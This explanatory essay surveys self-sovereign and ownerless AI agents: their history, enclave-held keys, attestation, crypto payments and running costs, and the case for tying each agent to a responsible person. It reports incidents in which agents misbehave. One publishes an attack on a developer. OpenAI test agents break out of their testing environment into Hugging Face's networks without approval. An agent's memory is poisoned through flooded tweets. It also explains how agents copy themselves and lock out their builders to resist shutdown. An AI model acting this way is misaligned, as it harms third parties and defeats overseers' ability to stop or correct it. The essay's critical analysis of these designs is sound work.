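# Fully autonomous, unmonitored software agents and the case for tying them to responsible people

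## What counts as a fully autonomous, unmonitored agent?

A fully autonomous, unmonitored agent is a computer program that pursues a goal, spends money and keeps running while no person watches it or can step in. Programmers and artists have imagined such software since the 1990s, and some legal scholars have taken up the idea. Parts of it now exist, such as programs that hold funds no bank can freeze, organisations whose treasuries run on code and, since 2024, AI systems with money of their own. An opposing proposal is that every such system should have an identified person or organisation who answers for what it does. Whether that is sensible, or even possible, depends a good deal on what "autonomous" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

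### The building blocks

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan (2026) uses planning a birthday party to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot asked for help returns a list of things to consider, while an agent works out a theme, draws up a guest list and shops for gifts.

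Researchers have not agreed on a much more exact definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading companies stress different features, with OpenAI emphasizing completing tasks independently for the user and Anthropic emphasizing the model directing its own process and choice of tools.

The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it its goal. In the party example, that is whoever typed the request. The operator can usually end the job, and so can others. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) explains that the owner of an ordinary agent pays for each call to the AI model and can stop paying at any time, while the company that serves the model can halt the agent by banning the account.

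A blockchain is a record shared by many computers, and no single party can alter it or switch it off. The US standards institute NIST (2019) explains that transactions are stored in blocks, each containing a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If Ana pays Ben one bitcoin and someone later deletes the payment from an old block, that block's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and the other computers reject the altered copy.

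Ana can spend her bitcoin because she has a private key, a secret number that produces signatures anyone can check without learning the number. If she loses the key, she can no longer spend the money, since no one can feasibly work the number out again. A thief who copies the key can spend all of it, and in general nobody can reverse the transfer. The network checks only the signature, not who she is, so a program can hold a key as well as a person can.

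A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and acts on them by fixed rules when someone calls it. In *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a client who locks $500 in a contract to pay for a website. If the builder reports the job finished and the client agrees, the contract releases the money. If the client disagrees, a judge decides after a seven-day wait. Ethereum's documentation, *Introduction to smart contracts*, compares a smart contract to a vending machine, which delivers a snack for the right coins without a shop assistant. By default nobody can delete a smart contract, and nobody can reverse an interaction with it.

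A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose rules and treasury run on smart contracts, usually with votes by holders of tokens (tradable units on a blockchain). A very small one might be seven people sharing a fund that pays out only when four of them sign. Buterin described DAOs as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". According to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a glossary article in Internet Policy Review, it is unclear whether "autonomous" requires that no human intervene at all, or only that no small group can steer the organisation on a whim.

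### Four meanings of "autonomous"

The dispute over DAOs is one example of a wider confusion about the word "autonomous". People who call a system autonomous may mean that it acts without step-by-step instruction, that nobody watches it, that nobody can stop it, or that no identifiable person is responsible for it.

Systems vary in how far they can act without step-by-step instruction. A thermostat applies one written rule, a trading program chooses the size and timing of orders that nobody listed in advance, and an AI agent may invent a whole plan. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this independence from how much a system can affect, because an agent can run unsupervised even if it has few tools, and one with broad access can constantly ask its user for approval.

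"Unmonitored" is hard to define because an agent that someone could watch may still go unwatched. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents on five levels by how small the user's role has become. At the top level, the agent plans and carries out everything, but the user still has activity logs and an emergency off switch. Someone could therefore watch and stop even the most autonomous agent on that scale, though the logs may go unread. Similarly, anyone can inspect every payment on a public blockchain, but often no one does, and those who do see addresses without names.

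Almost anything can be stopped if everyone acts together. NIST says the popular claim that "no one controls a blockchain" is not strictly true, and cites a 2013 case in which a faulty software release split Bitcoin's record into two competing versions. Buterin recounts that the operators of the large mining pools, the groups of computers that add new blocks, met in an online chat and agreed to back one version, which overtook the other after six hours. "Unstoppable" can reasonably mean, then, that no single party can stop the system without first persuading many others. Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call an agent autonomous if it acts without continuous oversight, though a higher power may still take over, and sovereign only if no higher power can override it.

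A system's responsible person is the identified human or organisation that must answer for it, which means accounting for what it does and facing the consequences. Traceability is the ability to identify that person from something the system did, whether or not they were watching.

Seven cases show how the properties combine. "Yes" means that the system has the property.

| System | Acts without step-by-step instruction | Nobody watches | Nobody can stop it | Nobody identifiable answers for it |
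|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Hardly: one fixed rule | Yes | No | No: the householder does |
| Trading program inside a bank | Yes, within limits | No: bank staff do | No | No: the bank does |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | No: the company follows its cars | No | No: a company does, though maker and operator may argue over which |
| Smart contract that nobody can change | No: fixed rules, and only when called | Varies | Yes | Varies: the publisher may be a known firm or a stranger |
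| DAO run by votes | No: members decide | No: members do | No, if the rules allow a vote to close it | Often yes |
| Personal AI agent left running overnight | Yes | Yes, until morning | No | Usually no: its operator does |
| Agent that alone holds its keys | Yes | Often | In part | Varies |

Each property can occur without the other three. The thermostat is unwatched but has little of the other three. The bank's program chooses its own trades, but staff can shut it off and the bank bears the losses. A smart contract that nobody can change may come from a named company that checks on it daily, in which case it is only unstoppable. The members of a DAO may debate every payment, follow the treasury closely and be able to vote to dissolve the DAO, but know one another only by blockchain address, so an outsider harmed by the DAO has no named person to write to.

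The overnight agent combines two of the properties. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a trial in which a personal agent started work by itself once its user had been away for more than 30 minutes, then chose its own tasks. Its policy allowed it to inspect, report, build tools and do reversible maintenance on the machine, but prohibited payments, publication and destructive changes. Nobody was watching, but the user could have come back and ended the session, and the agent clearly belonged to that user.

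In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Scott Shambaugh describes how an agent wrote and published an attack on him after he rejected its contribution to a widely used software library. Nobody knew whose agent it was. The operator eventually came forward, still anonymously, and had kept the agent running for six days after the attack appeared. Somebody could therefore have stopped the agent throughout, but Shambaugh had no way of finding out who.

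The table's last row is marked "in part" because an agent can have sole control of its private keys and still be shut down. If it keeps the keys in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read, nobody else can spend its money or sign in its name, but the owner can still unplug the machine.

### The newsletter that lost its owner

Fagan's main example is an algorithm that collects news stories from the web, sorts them by topic and emails them to paying subscribers. New readers sign up through an online form. The program can adjust its selection to the articles that readers spend longest on, and its price to inflation and demand. The example involves no rebellion and little intelligence. Fagan compares the program to a vending machine, which also sells without a shop assistant, but the program needs nobody to restock it because it produces what it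 sells.

At first, an owner manages the newsletter's mailing list and collects the fees, but automated payments and smart contracts can take over even those chores. If the record of who owns the newsletter is then lost, the issues keep going out and the subscriptions keep coming in, because nothing in the program depends on that record. The newsletter would also have to pay its own bills, such as server rent and fees for outside software services. Fagan mentions these costs when discussing the economist Tyler Cowen's scenario in which agents create further agents that nobody asked for. A newsletter with an income could cover its costs in the same way.

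Fagan asks how to tax the newsletter and proposes rules for giving such software a new owner. Now suppose the newsletter sends its subscribers a false story that ruins a local shop. The shopkeeper can write to the newsletter's address, but no person is there to print a correction or pay for the damage. The hosting company could switch off the server if it knew of a reason to, but until then the program will keep sending new issues.

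### Self-sovereign, rogue, ownerless

Three labels for troublesome agents often get mixed up, and the newsletter helps to keep them apart.

A self-sovereign agent controls its own keys and pays for its own computing, so that no human can override it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions: the agent works without real-time oversight, earns and spends money without depending on a fixed human sponsor, can move or copy itself so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and adapts when its surroundings change. The paper arranges these into four levels. Agents on the first level, which the paper describes as typical today, run on accounts and computing that a sponsor provides. An agent on the second level, which is the highest the newsletter could reach, covers its own costs but stops when its host shuts it down. On the third level, an agent can set up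 copies elsewhere, and on the fourth it can also rewrite its own strategies and code.

A rogue agent acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, whether or not they can still stop it. Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses an incident at OpenAI to distinguish rogue agents from self-sovereign ones. Agents being tested exploited weaknesses in the company's internal testing environment, reached the open internet and got into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's knowledge or approval. But the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have unplugged them as a last resort. Ball also applies "rogue" to self-sovereign agents that commit crimes. The narrower definition above is more useful, because an agent can break the law exactly as its operator wished.

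An ownerless agent has no identifiable person or organisation behind it, whether by accident or by design. The newsletter became ownerless by accident, but it isn't rogue, because it does what its maker built it to do. The agents in the OpenAI incident were rogue but had an owner. A self-sovereign agent can also have somebody behind it. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy of an agent keeps a private wallet for its running costs and passes part of its surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer. The developer could be well known and make good money from the agent without having any control over it.

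### The proposal

The proposal is that every autonomous system should always be traceable to an identified person or organisation that answers for what it does. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale includes a version of this as the last of four rules in *The New Laws of Robotics*. He argues that robotic systems and AI must always indicate who created, controls and owns them, and that some designated party should be responsible for what they do. The Jakarta Post's *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019) reported his reason as being that "we don't know how to punish machines", but we do know how to punish people.

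The proposal addresses only one of the four properties, the lack of an identifiable person who answers for the agent. The agent may still make its own plans and run unobserved. Identifying someone also doesn't ensure that they can shut the agent down. The known publisher of an unchangeable smart contract might owe compensation for the harm it does but be as unable as anyone else to stop it. Pasquale would partly address this problem by requiring creators to build in limits on how their code can evolve. Ball asks for less. He wants agents to carry lasting identifiers that lead back to a responsible actor, and in many cases a compulsory tie to a human user, but he would let self-sovereign agents with no human behind them do business as long as they obey the law.

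The newsletter would satisfy the bare proposal as soon as its record named a real owner again, even if that owner never opened an issue.

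## Who has hoped for software that runs without people, and why?

Fagan's newsletter became ownerless by accident, but people have proposed building ownerless software on purpose since the 1990s, mostly in mailing-list posts, blog articles and art projects. Some only wanted contracts that nobody could break, while others hoped for a kind of digital life.

### Contracts, and programs that pay their own way

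Smart contracts began as an answer to the high cost of making and enforcing agreements with strangers in other countries. In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1997) argued that this cost remained high even though transport, manufacturing and communication had become cheap. He proposed building a contract's terms into machinery so that breaking them would cost more than it was worth. His example was the vending machine, which holds less money than it would cost to break in.

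Szabo's longer example is a car bought on credit. A digital lock that opens only for the owner keeps thieves out, but it also keeps out the bank if the owner stops paying. So the designer adds a back door that the bank can use only after missed payments and that closes permanently once the final payment is made. The program also needs exceptions because, as Szabo points out, it shouldn't disable the car while it is doing 75 on the freeway.

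A buyer and a bank are involved throughout this example. *Smart Contracts Glossary* (Szabo, 1995) defines an agent as a person or organisation, or a program that one of them controls and that acts on their behalf. Szabo allowed people to use pseudonyms, so an outsider might not know who they were. But he wanted contracts that need less trust, and his plan did not include ownerless software.

The cryptographer Adam Back went further in *autonomous agents* (Back, 1998), posted that January to the Cypherpunks mailing list, whose members wanted cryptography to protect people from governments and companies. He proposed a market in processor time, bandwidth and disk space where programs would rent what they needed. The programs could send their profits to their creators or spend them on spreading further. One use he had in mind was remailers, which forward email without revealing the sender.

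Back saw immediately that an agent might pay its way by breaking into computers and sending the stolen documents to its operator through a remailer. He also noticed that an operator can spread his legal risk among the owners of rented computers if nobody expects them to check every program they run. He counted that as an attraction, so blurred responsibility was part of the appeal of such agents from early on.

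Bitcoin later provided money that a program could hold. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* traces the idea of Bitcoin-using agents to a 2011 forum post by a user called julz. In *StorJ*, the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell (2011) turned the idea into a detailed design for a file-storage service. Customers would pay for each day of storage and each byte transferred, and the program would use the income to rent more servers and install copies of itself.

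StorJ can't find new hosting companies on its own, so it buys that knowledge from people. Someone writes a script for an unfamiliar host and funds a new copy. The parent program tests the copy, sends it customers and takes a share of its profits. Once the copy has proved itself, the investor gets the money back with interest, and the copy takes control of its own affairs. Maxwell also imagined StorJ ordering its own incorporation through web forms. He wrote that it would deal with people "as a peer, not as a tool" and be the first digital life form to deserve the name.

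### Companies without managers

In September 2013 the engineer Stan Larimer and his son Dan, a software developer, recast the idea as a corporation. Stan credits Dan with coining the name "distributed autonomous corporation", or DAC, although *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* notes that enthusiasts had used the concept informally in forums before it caught on that year. The term "decentralized autonomous organization" is older, and appears in the title of a 1997 paper about a smart home modelled on the immune system.

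Larimer (2013), in *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics*, described Bitcoin as an unmanned company whose shares are its coins and whose employees are the computers that process payments. He rewrote Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics for such companies, or DACs. A DAC must obey its published business rules, must not change them without its stakeholders' consent, and must protect its own existence as long as doing so doesn't conflict with the first two laws.

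Larimer's version of Asimov's laws has no equivalent of the first, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. He accepted that somebody could design a DAC to rob its customers, provided the published code showed this. Publishing the code gives customers some protection, since they can read the rules and go elsewhere. It doesn't protect the shopkeeper whom the newsletter ruined, because she never agreed to the newsletter's rules or did business with it.

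Larimer also thought a DAC should quickly stop depending on the people who made it, because courts can issue injunctions against a creator and agencies can demand a back door. He wrote that nobody would want to regulate such companies, "and happily you can't".

Within days, Vitalik Buterin (2013) took up the subject in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*. Factories had replaced manual workers with machines and kept the managers, and Buterin asked whether software could replace the managers instead. A company's mission statement would become code that earns revenue, pays people for jobs and finds hardware to run on. People would still do the work that software can't.

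Buterin criticized the idea of a corporation made of code better than most of its opponents did. Such a corporation has to learn facts from somebody, and *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (Buterin, 2013) shows how that can go wrong. Suppose Bitcoin issued more coins whenever its price rose, and the computers that add blocks reported the price. The owners of those computers earn the new coins, so they gain by reporting $115 when the true price is $114. Once everyone does this, they can safely report $116, then $117, and the currency collapses in hyperinflation. Berlin's weather is an easier fact to collect because hardly anyone gains by lying about it.

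An attacker could also pose as several thousand servers, win a majority and empty the corporation's wallet. When an outside service changes or closes, the code can't determine how to respond, so the corporation has to "rely on humans for support". Buterin summed up the idea as "software directing humans" and left open whether it was possible. Buterin (2013) begins his discussion of uses for such corporations, in *Bootstrapping a Decentralized Autonomous Corporation, Part 3*, with another developer's suggestion of a decentralised Dropbox, which is close to StorJ.

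Buterin's 2014 guide to the terminology has a separate category for autonomous agents, which can run without anyone knowing they exist, as computer viruses already do. He thought useful ones would be among the hardest things to build. For example, a dishonest hosting company could find copies of a self-replicating service and replace them with versions that cheat, and the remaining copies would have to detect the replacements.

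### Cars, plants and forests

The best-known example from those years is a taxi that owns itself. In a talk in Edinburgh on 23 August 2013, Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer who had worked at Google, described how machines could become economic agents, according to Duivestein's *The Future of Money* (2014). The BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* later described his plan, in which passengers would post where they want to go and driverless taxis would bid for the ride. Each car would pay for its own fuel, insurance and repairs, and hire programmers to improve its code. It would test each update on half its pick-ups before adopting it.

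Cars with spare money would pool it to order new ones from a factory, and each new car would pay its "parents" a share of its profits until it had paid off the debt. A car that couldn't find enough work might park itself for a while or drive to another city. Eventually it would run out of fuel, go bankrupt and become scrap. Hearn's reason for the idea was that an owner wants profit, whereas a car without one could keep just enough to get through lean periods. He told the BBC that the cars were a thought experiment and that he wasn't working on them.

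Artists tried the idea on a smaller scale. Plantoid is a series of plant-like sculptures begun in 2015 by Okhaos, a collective that Primavera De Filippi founded. According to CoinDesk (2015), each sculpture collects bitcoin in its own wallet, and when it has enough, perhaps $1,000 for the first one, smart contracts commission people to make new sculptures. Bitcoin Magazine adds that members of a DAO propose designs for the next sculpture and bid on the work. De Filippi wanted to illustrate entities that are "completely independent and self-sufficient", but Plantoids fall short of that because people pay for, choose and build every new one.

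The terra0 project applied the same idea to land. Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire (2016), then at the Berlin University of the Arts, proposed a forest that starts out in debt to the project's founders. A smart contract sells licences to log certain trees and uses the income to buy back the founders' tokens. Once it has bought them all, the forest is its own sole shareholder.

terra0's work in 2018 was more modest. The LAS Art Foundation describes a bonsai with sensors that measured its soil moisture and temperature, and software that hired carers with money from visitors. The group also planted 100 dahlias and turned each one into a digital artwork. Paul Seidler told The Elysian that one of the first questions people ask is what a self-owning forest would do if someone walked in and cut down a tree. The forest would need a person to call the police or sue on its behalf.

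A smart contract that sells only digital goods avoids the problem of the trespasser. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, written in 2022 and posted in 2024 by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, describes contracts that each generate a picture of a branching figure from a short digital "genome". The contracts sell tokens that record ownership of the pictures for ether, Ethereum's currency. A contract that has earned enough copies itself with a few random changes, so contracts whose pictures sell best leave the most descendants.

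Since smart contracts act only when called, these pay anyone who calls them slightly more than the call costs, which gives strangers a reason to keep them going. The population had reached 225 on a test network when the paper was written. Because ether on a test network isn't real money, the trial showed that the copying works but not whether buyers would support it. Masumori and colleagues wanted an agent that lives "for itself, not as a tool for humans", so, as with Maxwell's StorJ, usefulness was not the aim. Once they had released the agent, they considered themselves on an equal footing with it.

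### What the builders say

Most of these texts are one person's proposal, but Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people who had experience of deploying agents that hold their own keys. Each interview was an audio call lasting 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers found interviewees by emailing known developers and following up referrals. The group included developers and founders at companies that rent out decentralised computing, a games developer, a manager at a crypto-finance firm, an investor and several researchers. Hu and colleagues also transcribed ten public recordings, eight from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum and two that interviewees had recommended. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes, and colleagues reviewed the result.

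The interviewees' main motive was distrust of people. One believed that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Another argued that an agent's tokens are safer when the agent holds the keys, because no human insider can suddenly sell them all. A third thought that people who deposit money with an agent need proof that nobody has hijacked it, and that only a secure enclave can provide this. Several disliked the power of the companies that run ordinary AI services. There was also a practical motive, since an agent keeps carrying out a policy after its makers leave and can make a payment at 3 a.m. without anyone getting up to sign it.

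Some of the support described in the interviews sounds more like gambling than trust in incorruptible machines. The crypto-finance manager said the people who put money behind Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own wallet, treated that money like game tokens they didn't mind losing.

The builders also admitted to many problems. They disagreed about what a decentralised agent was. One pointed out that ordinary companies run the AI models, the logic connecting them and the platforms the agents post on. Another had built an agent whose own developer couldn't get into its email or Twitter account, but he also described a key system that let one person, a group or a DAO vote approve changes. Whether a human still controls such an agent depends on who holds that key.

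Stopping an agent was the hardest problem. An off switch inside an enclave is difficult to build, and one interviewee doubted that anyone could prove an agent had shut down for good. Hu and colleagues argue that without a switch, nobody can correct an unreliable AI model, but a switch brings back the human control that the design was supposed to remove. The builders of Spore.fun, an experiment with agents that reproduce, added a switch that stops an agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. This removes unpopular agents, but a popular agent could do a lot of harm without triggering it.

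Without breaking the enclave, attackers flooded one Spore.fun agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until its stored memory listed the agent as the token's owner. One developer said that although someone else had launched his agent's coin, his team controlled whether the agent ran and so remained legally responsible for whatever it did.

The study interviewed only thirteen people, some of whom recruited others, and nearly all of them build or fund these systems. They can't represent the whole industry, but the interviews are good evidence of what builders believe. The admissions are more credible than the enthusiasm because they go against the speakers' interests. The study includes no interviews with people who lost money to such an agent or were harmed by something it published.

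Buterin spoke at the same summit, and by then he wanted "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel" rather than "software directing humans". His view may have changed mainly because the software was different. In 2013 he was imagining fixed rules that anyone could check, whereas an AI model can surprise its own makers. Another speaker, Tomasz Stanczak, also contrasted strict code with models that hallucinate. Buterin still saw many uses for AI inside DAOs, such as moderating discussions and helping to fund public projects.

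### Four reasons, and what is wrong with them

Larimer cared most about rules that nobody can bend. He argued that organisations start out with high ideals but their executives later give in to temptation or pressure, whereas a DAC that starts out honest stays honest. This is an advantage for simple tasks, like holding a deposit until both sides have signed. But such rules are also hard to repair. In 2016, an attacker used a bug to take $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO, and Ethereum's community had to split the blockchain to restore the money. Larimer's argument is weaker still for AI agents. An enclave can prove that nobody has tampered with a program, but the program may have hardly any fixed rules to protect if it contains a model whose next decision nobody can predict.

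Back's remailers were meant to resist censorship. Larimer made the broader argument that nobody should be in charge of a system, because a government can threaten anyone who is. People who live under a bad government have good reason to find this persuasive. But the same protection covers Back's burglar, because a network that checks only signatures and payments treats stolen medical records the same as newspaper archives. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) states the objection as "nobody can stop what nobody owns". The protection is also incomplete in practice, since most of today's agents fail when someone cuts off their data feeds, as one of the interviewed developers pointed out.

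This is the only one of the four reasons that directly conflicts with having a responsible person. If a company puts its name to a contract it has no power to alter, customers still get rules that no one can bend and no manager who can steal from them. But a dissident who puts her name to a banned archive risks prison. Anyone who wants every agent to be traceable has to accept that risk to her or make an exception.

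The hope of doing without managers who could steal goes back to bookkeeping controls. For example, a cinema has one employee sell the tickets and another collect them, so that pocketing the money takes two dishonest people. Szabo complained that accountants use such controls on staff but trust the managers, and he wanted smart contracts to guard against managers too. Hearn similarly promised that his taxis could prove what software they were running, so there would be "no risk" of them ripping off a customer.

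Without a manager, the people who write the code, supply the data or buy up the votes can still cheat, and so can an outsider like Buterin's attacker with thousands of fake servers. The victim may also have less recourse. An embezzling manager can be identified and may have assets to recover, while the Bitcoin Wiki concedes that agents are "potentially easy to scam" and can't go to court to recover what they lose. The law review article *Distributed Governance* adds the risk of free riding, where every token holder leaves the checking to the others and it doesn't get done.

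Lower cost is the weakest of the four reasons. Szabo's car lock might well be cheaper than sending someone to repossess a car, and Hearn's taxis would have no shareholders to pay. But David Bailey, a car industry expert, told the BBC that big fleets would still have lower purchase and running costs than a car operating on its own. Removing the need for trust also takes much more computation. In one of Buterin's early designs, many computers jointly run a program without any of them seeing its secrets, and the work grows with the cube of their number. Ten computers need about 1,000 steps, and a thousand need about a billion, for a calculation that one trusted machine could do almost at once.

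### Hoping for such agents and expecting them

Wanting software that runs without people is different from predicting it, and some authors did only one. Larimer did both, and called honest unmanned companies "inevitable". Hearn wanted self-owning cars but expected Google and Uber to dominate the roads, and thought of his idea as a reaction against that. In his talk *Fight for the right to be ruled by machines* (Hearn, 2015), he described a future in which politics gets so bad that some people trust only computers to run critical infrastructure. The summary presents this future as a possible scenario, although the title sounds like a demand. Masumori and colleagues made little or no forecast and built such software.

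Others, such as Dean Ball, expect self-sustaining agents but do not campaign for them. Hu and Fangting imagine a 2035 technical standard that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir.

They wrote it because they think agents will lose their owners without anyone intending it. In their account, people deploy agents "to earn", and each agent pays its own bills and passes on what is left. If the owner then dies or loses the keys, the agent goes on trading, because nothing on the blockchain shows whether its owner is alive.

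## How can a program hold money and keep running with nobody in charge?

An agent can outlast its owner only if it can run from day to day without them. It has to keep its money somewhere, decide what to spend, and keep paying for a computer and an AI model. A smart contract can hold money with almost no outside help, but an AI agent needs more equipment, most of which belongs to other people.

### Money in a contract

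To put a smart contract on a blockchain, a developer sends the network a message containing the program's code. The network stores the code at an address, and anyone can then send assets there, just as they could pay a person. No private key unlocks those assets, which can leave only under the conditions set in the code.

Someone calls the contract by sending it a signed message and paying a fee called gas. In Buterin's example of the $500 website job, the builder's report is one call and the client's agreement is another. When the client agrees, every computer that checks the network's transactions runs the contract's code, gets the same answer and records that the $500 now belongs to the builder.

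All this repetition makes the result hard to falsify, but it is also expensive. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), computing on a blockchain can cost several orders of magnitude more than in the cloud, so an agent's AI model has to run somewhere else. A contract also can't keep a secret, such as the password to a Twitter account it pays for, because by default everyone can read what it stores.

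A secure enclave has roughly the opposite strengths to a blockchain. It can keep a password or private key secret from everyone, but it sits in one machine, which somebody can turn off. Builders of self-sovereign agents combine the two, putting the money on a blockchain and the key and decision-making in an enclave.

### A key that nobody has seen

Most mobile phones contain an enclave, which guards things like the face data that unlocks the phone. Server processors from Intel and AMD have them too. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read every program's memory, so whoever controls the operating system can copy any key. With an enclave, the processor blocks that access, even for the administrator.

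A program running in an enclave can generate a random number and use it as its private key. It publishes the matching address so that people can pay it. It signs its own payments inside the enclave and releases only the signatures, so the key never leaves. The person who started the program chose its code and perhaps rented the machine, but has never seen the key and can't spend the money.

If a developer makes a key in the usual way and promises to delete it, nobody can check that the developer no longer has it. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* gives this as the reason for building TEE_HEE, a chatbot with an Ethereum wallet and its own Twitter account. Its builders came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, which does blockchain research.

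The Twitter account was harder to hand over than the wallet because a human had opened the account and knew the password. The program in the enclave had to take over both the Twitter account and the email account behind it by setting new passwords and removing other means of access, such as a linked phone number. After that, the program posted every 30 minutes, and its builders could no longer post in its name.

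### What attestation proves

People reading those posts still couldn't see inside the enclave, so they couldn't tell whether a person was writing them. Remote attestation lets them check. The processor issues a signed certificate containing a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. A sceptic can compute the fingerprint of the published code and compare the two. The signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, which shows that the enclave is genuine.

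The program can also add a short statement of its own to the certificate. TEE_HEE's statement named the Twitter account, and the program produced it right after changing the password. That tied the account to one particular piece of code.

The certificate identifies the code but does not show whether it is any good, so somebody still has to read and judge it. Allen and colleagues point out that if the developer keeps the code secret, the certificate shows only that some unknown program ran unaltered.

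An enclave's certificate also proves nothing if the hardware is compromised, and enclaves have a mixed security record. Their designers mainly guarded against software attacks, not attackers with physical access to the machine. Today's server enclaves encrypt identical data in identical ways, and an attack called TEE.Fail exploits this by tapping the connection between processor and memory. An earlier flaw, ÆPIC Leak, let an attacker extract secrets and forge certificates using software alone. Outsiders also can't rule out that a manufacturer has helped a spy agency certify a fake enclave.

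Even without breaking in, the machine's owner can sometimes interrupt a program and restart it from an earlier saved state, so that it loses everything recorded since. "Nobody can read the key" means that nobody can without a flaw in the chip or skilled access to the machine. That is probably good enough for a newsletter with $1,100, but for a wallet holding millions, it matters a great deal who can get into the server room.

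### Getting paid and paying

An agent with a blockchain address can receive money from anyone. Spending it is harder, since most sellers expect a customer with a name and a bank account. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that a program can't become a customer in conventional finance on its own, because someone has to open an account, pass identity checks and settle who is liable. A blockchain address requires none of this. Self-sovereign agents would therefore have to buy from sellers that accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues name two services that already sell access to AI models this way. Some cloud companies also accept cryptocurrency for computing.

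A payment system called x402 makes such purchases quick. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's designers reserved for charging small sums for pages. The idea never caught on, and Allen and colleagues blame the effort of repeatedly deciding whether something is worth a few cents. A program can make that decision instantly by following a spending rule. It requests data or a model's answer, pays immediately and receives it. It usually pays in stablecoins, tokens pegged to the US dollar, to avoid the price swings of a currency like ether.

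A wallet lets an agent pay without asking anyone's approval, but a connection to an ordinary bank can do the same, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still shut them down. Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, which Allen and colleagues list among the field's misconceptions. Gong assumes throughout that a person or institution remains the legal principal, the party for whom the agent acts.

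### The newsletter's budget

The four conditions for a self-sovereign agent set by Qu and colleagues have names: operational independence, resource autonomy, persistence and adaptive capability. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, calls the third one "distributed presence", which is clearer, because the agent survives by being in several places. A sealed key and a means of payment give an agent only part of its resource autonomy. It also has to earn enough, and the paper puts the break-even condition like this:

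E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a month. The costs on the right are for running the AI model (inference), using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying blockchain fees and redoing failed work.

Fagan's newsletter illustrates this, with invented figures. Suppose it charges each subscriber $2 a month and spends $310 a month: $180 on the model, $40 on news feeds, $60 on servers, $10 on fees and $20 on failed work. It breaks even at 155 subscribers. With 200 it gains $90 a month, and with 100 it loses $110. If it has saved $1,100, which takes a little over a year with 200 subscribers, it can keep running for ten months with 100.

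These results depend heavily on costs and on the value of the reserve. If the price of using the model halves, monthly costs fall to $220, the loss with 100 subscribers shrinks to $20, and the same reserve lasts 55 months. If failed work costs $120 instead of $20, even the newsletter with 200 subscribers loses $10 a month. If the newsletter with 100 subscribers keeps its reserve in ether and the price of ether halves, the reserve lasts five months instead of ten.

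Distributed presence works only if the agent starts new copies faster than others take them down. Each copy costs money, and the newsletter's $90 surplus would cover one spare server at $60 a month but not two. Ball considers the cost of computing the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI agents, since most other software costs almost nothing to run. An agent that steals computing power avoids this limit, at least until someone notices the theft.

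Qu and colleagues describe adaptive capability as a cycle in which the agent watches its results, proposes a change, tests it, adopts it and keeps monitoring. The agent running the newsletter might charge some new readers $3 and go back to $2 if too few sign up. In the paper's model, the agent can change its methods but not the goal its developer set. Qu and colleagues chose this limit to keep the analysis manageable, and they say that agents that rewrite their own goals would raise different and poorly understood problems.

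### Out of money, but not dead

An agent that runs out of money stops, but it isn't erased. Hu and Fangting describe it as frozen until someone tops up its wallet, possibly decades later. This is almost literally true of a smart contract, because the network keeps storing its code and balance. A call made after twenty years without use would work as long as the blockchain was still running.

The newsletter is more fragile because it needs a server. When its reserve runs out after ten months, the host suspends the machine and the emails stop. If the code, the mailing list and the key survive in storage, anyone willing to pay the bill could bring it back, whether a loyal reader or someone who wants to reach its subscribers. A stopped program can't detect a payment, so the host's billing system or a person would have to restart it.

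If the host instead deletes the storage, along with the only copy of the key, nobody can ever spend what is left at that address, and the agent is permanently gone unless it had copies elsewhere. Until the storage is deleted, it is safer to think of a bankrupt agent as paused. Someone could revive it without owning it or knowing much about what it does.

### What still gets in the way

Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design, in which even leading agents delivered acceptable work only about 2.5% of the time in 2025. Agents have improved so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to what they can earn now. Qu and colleagues also argue that an agent could support itself by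 making a profit in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time.

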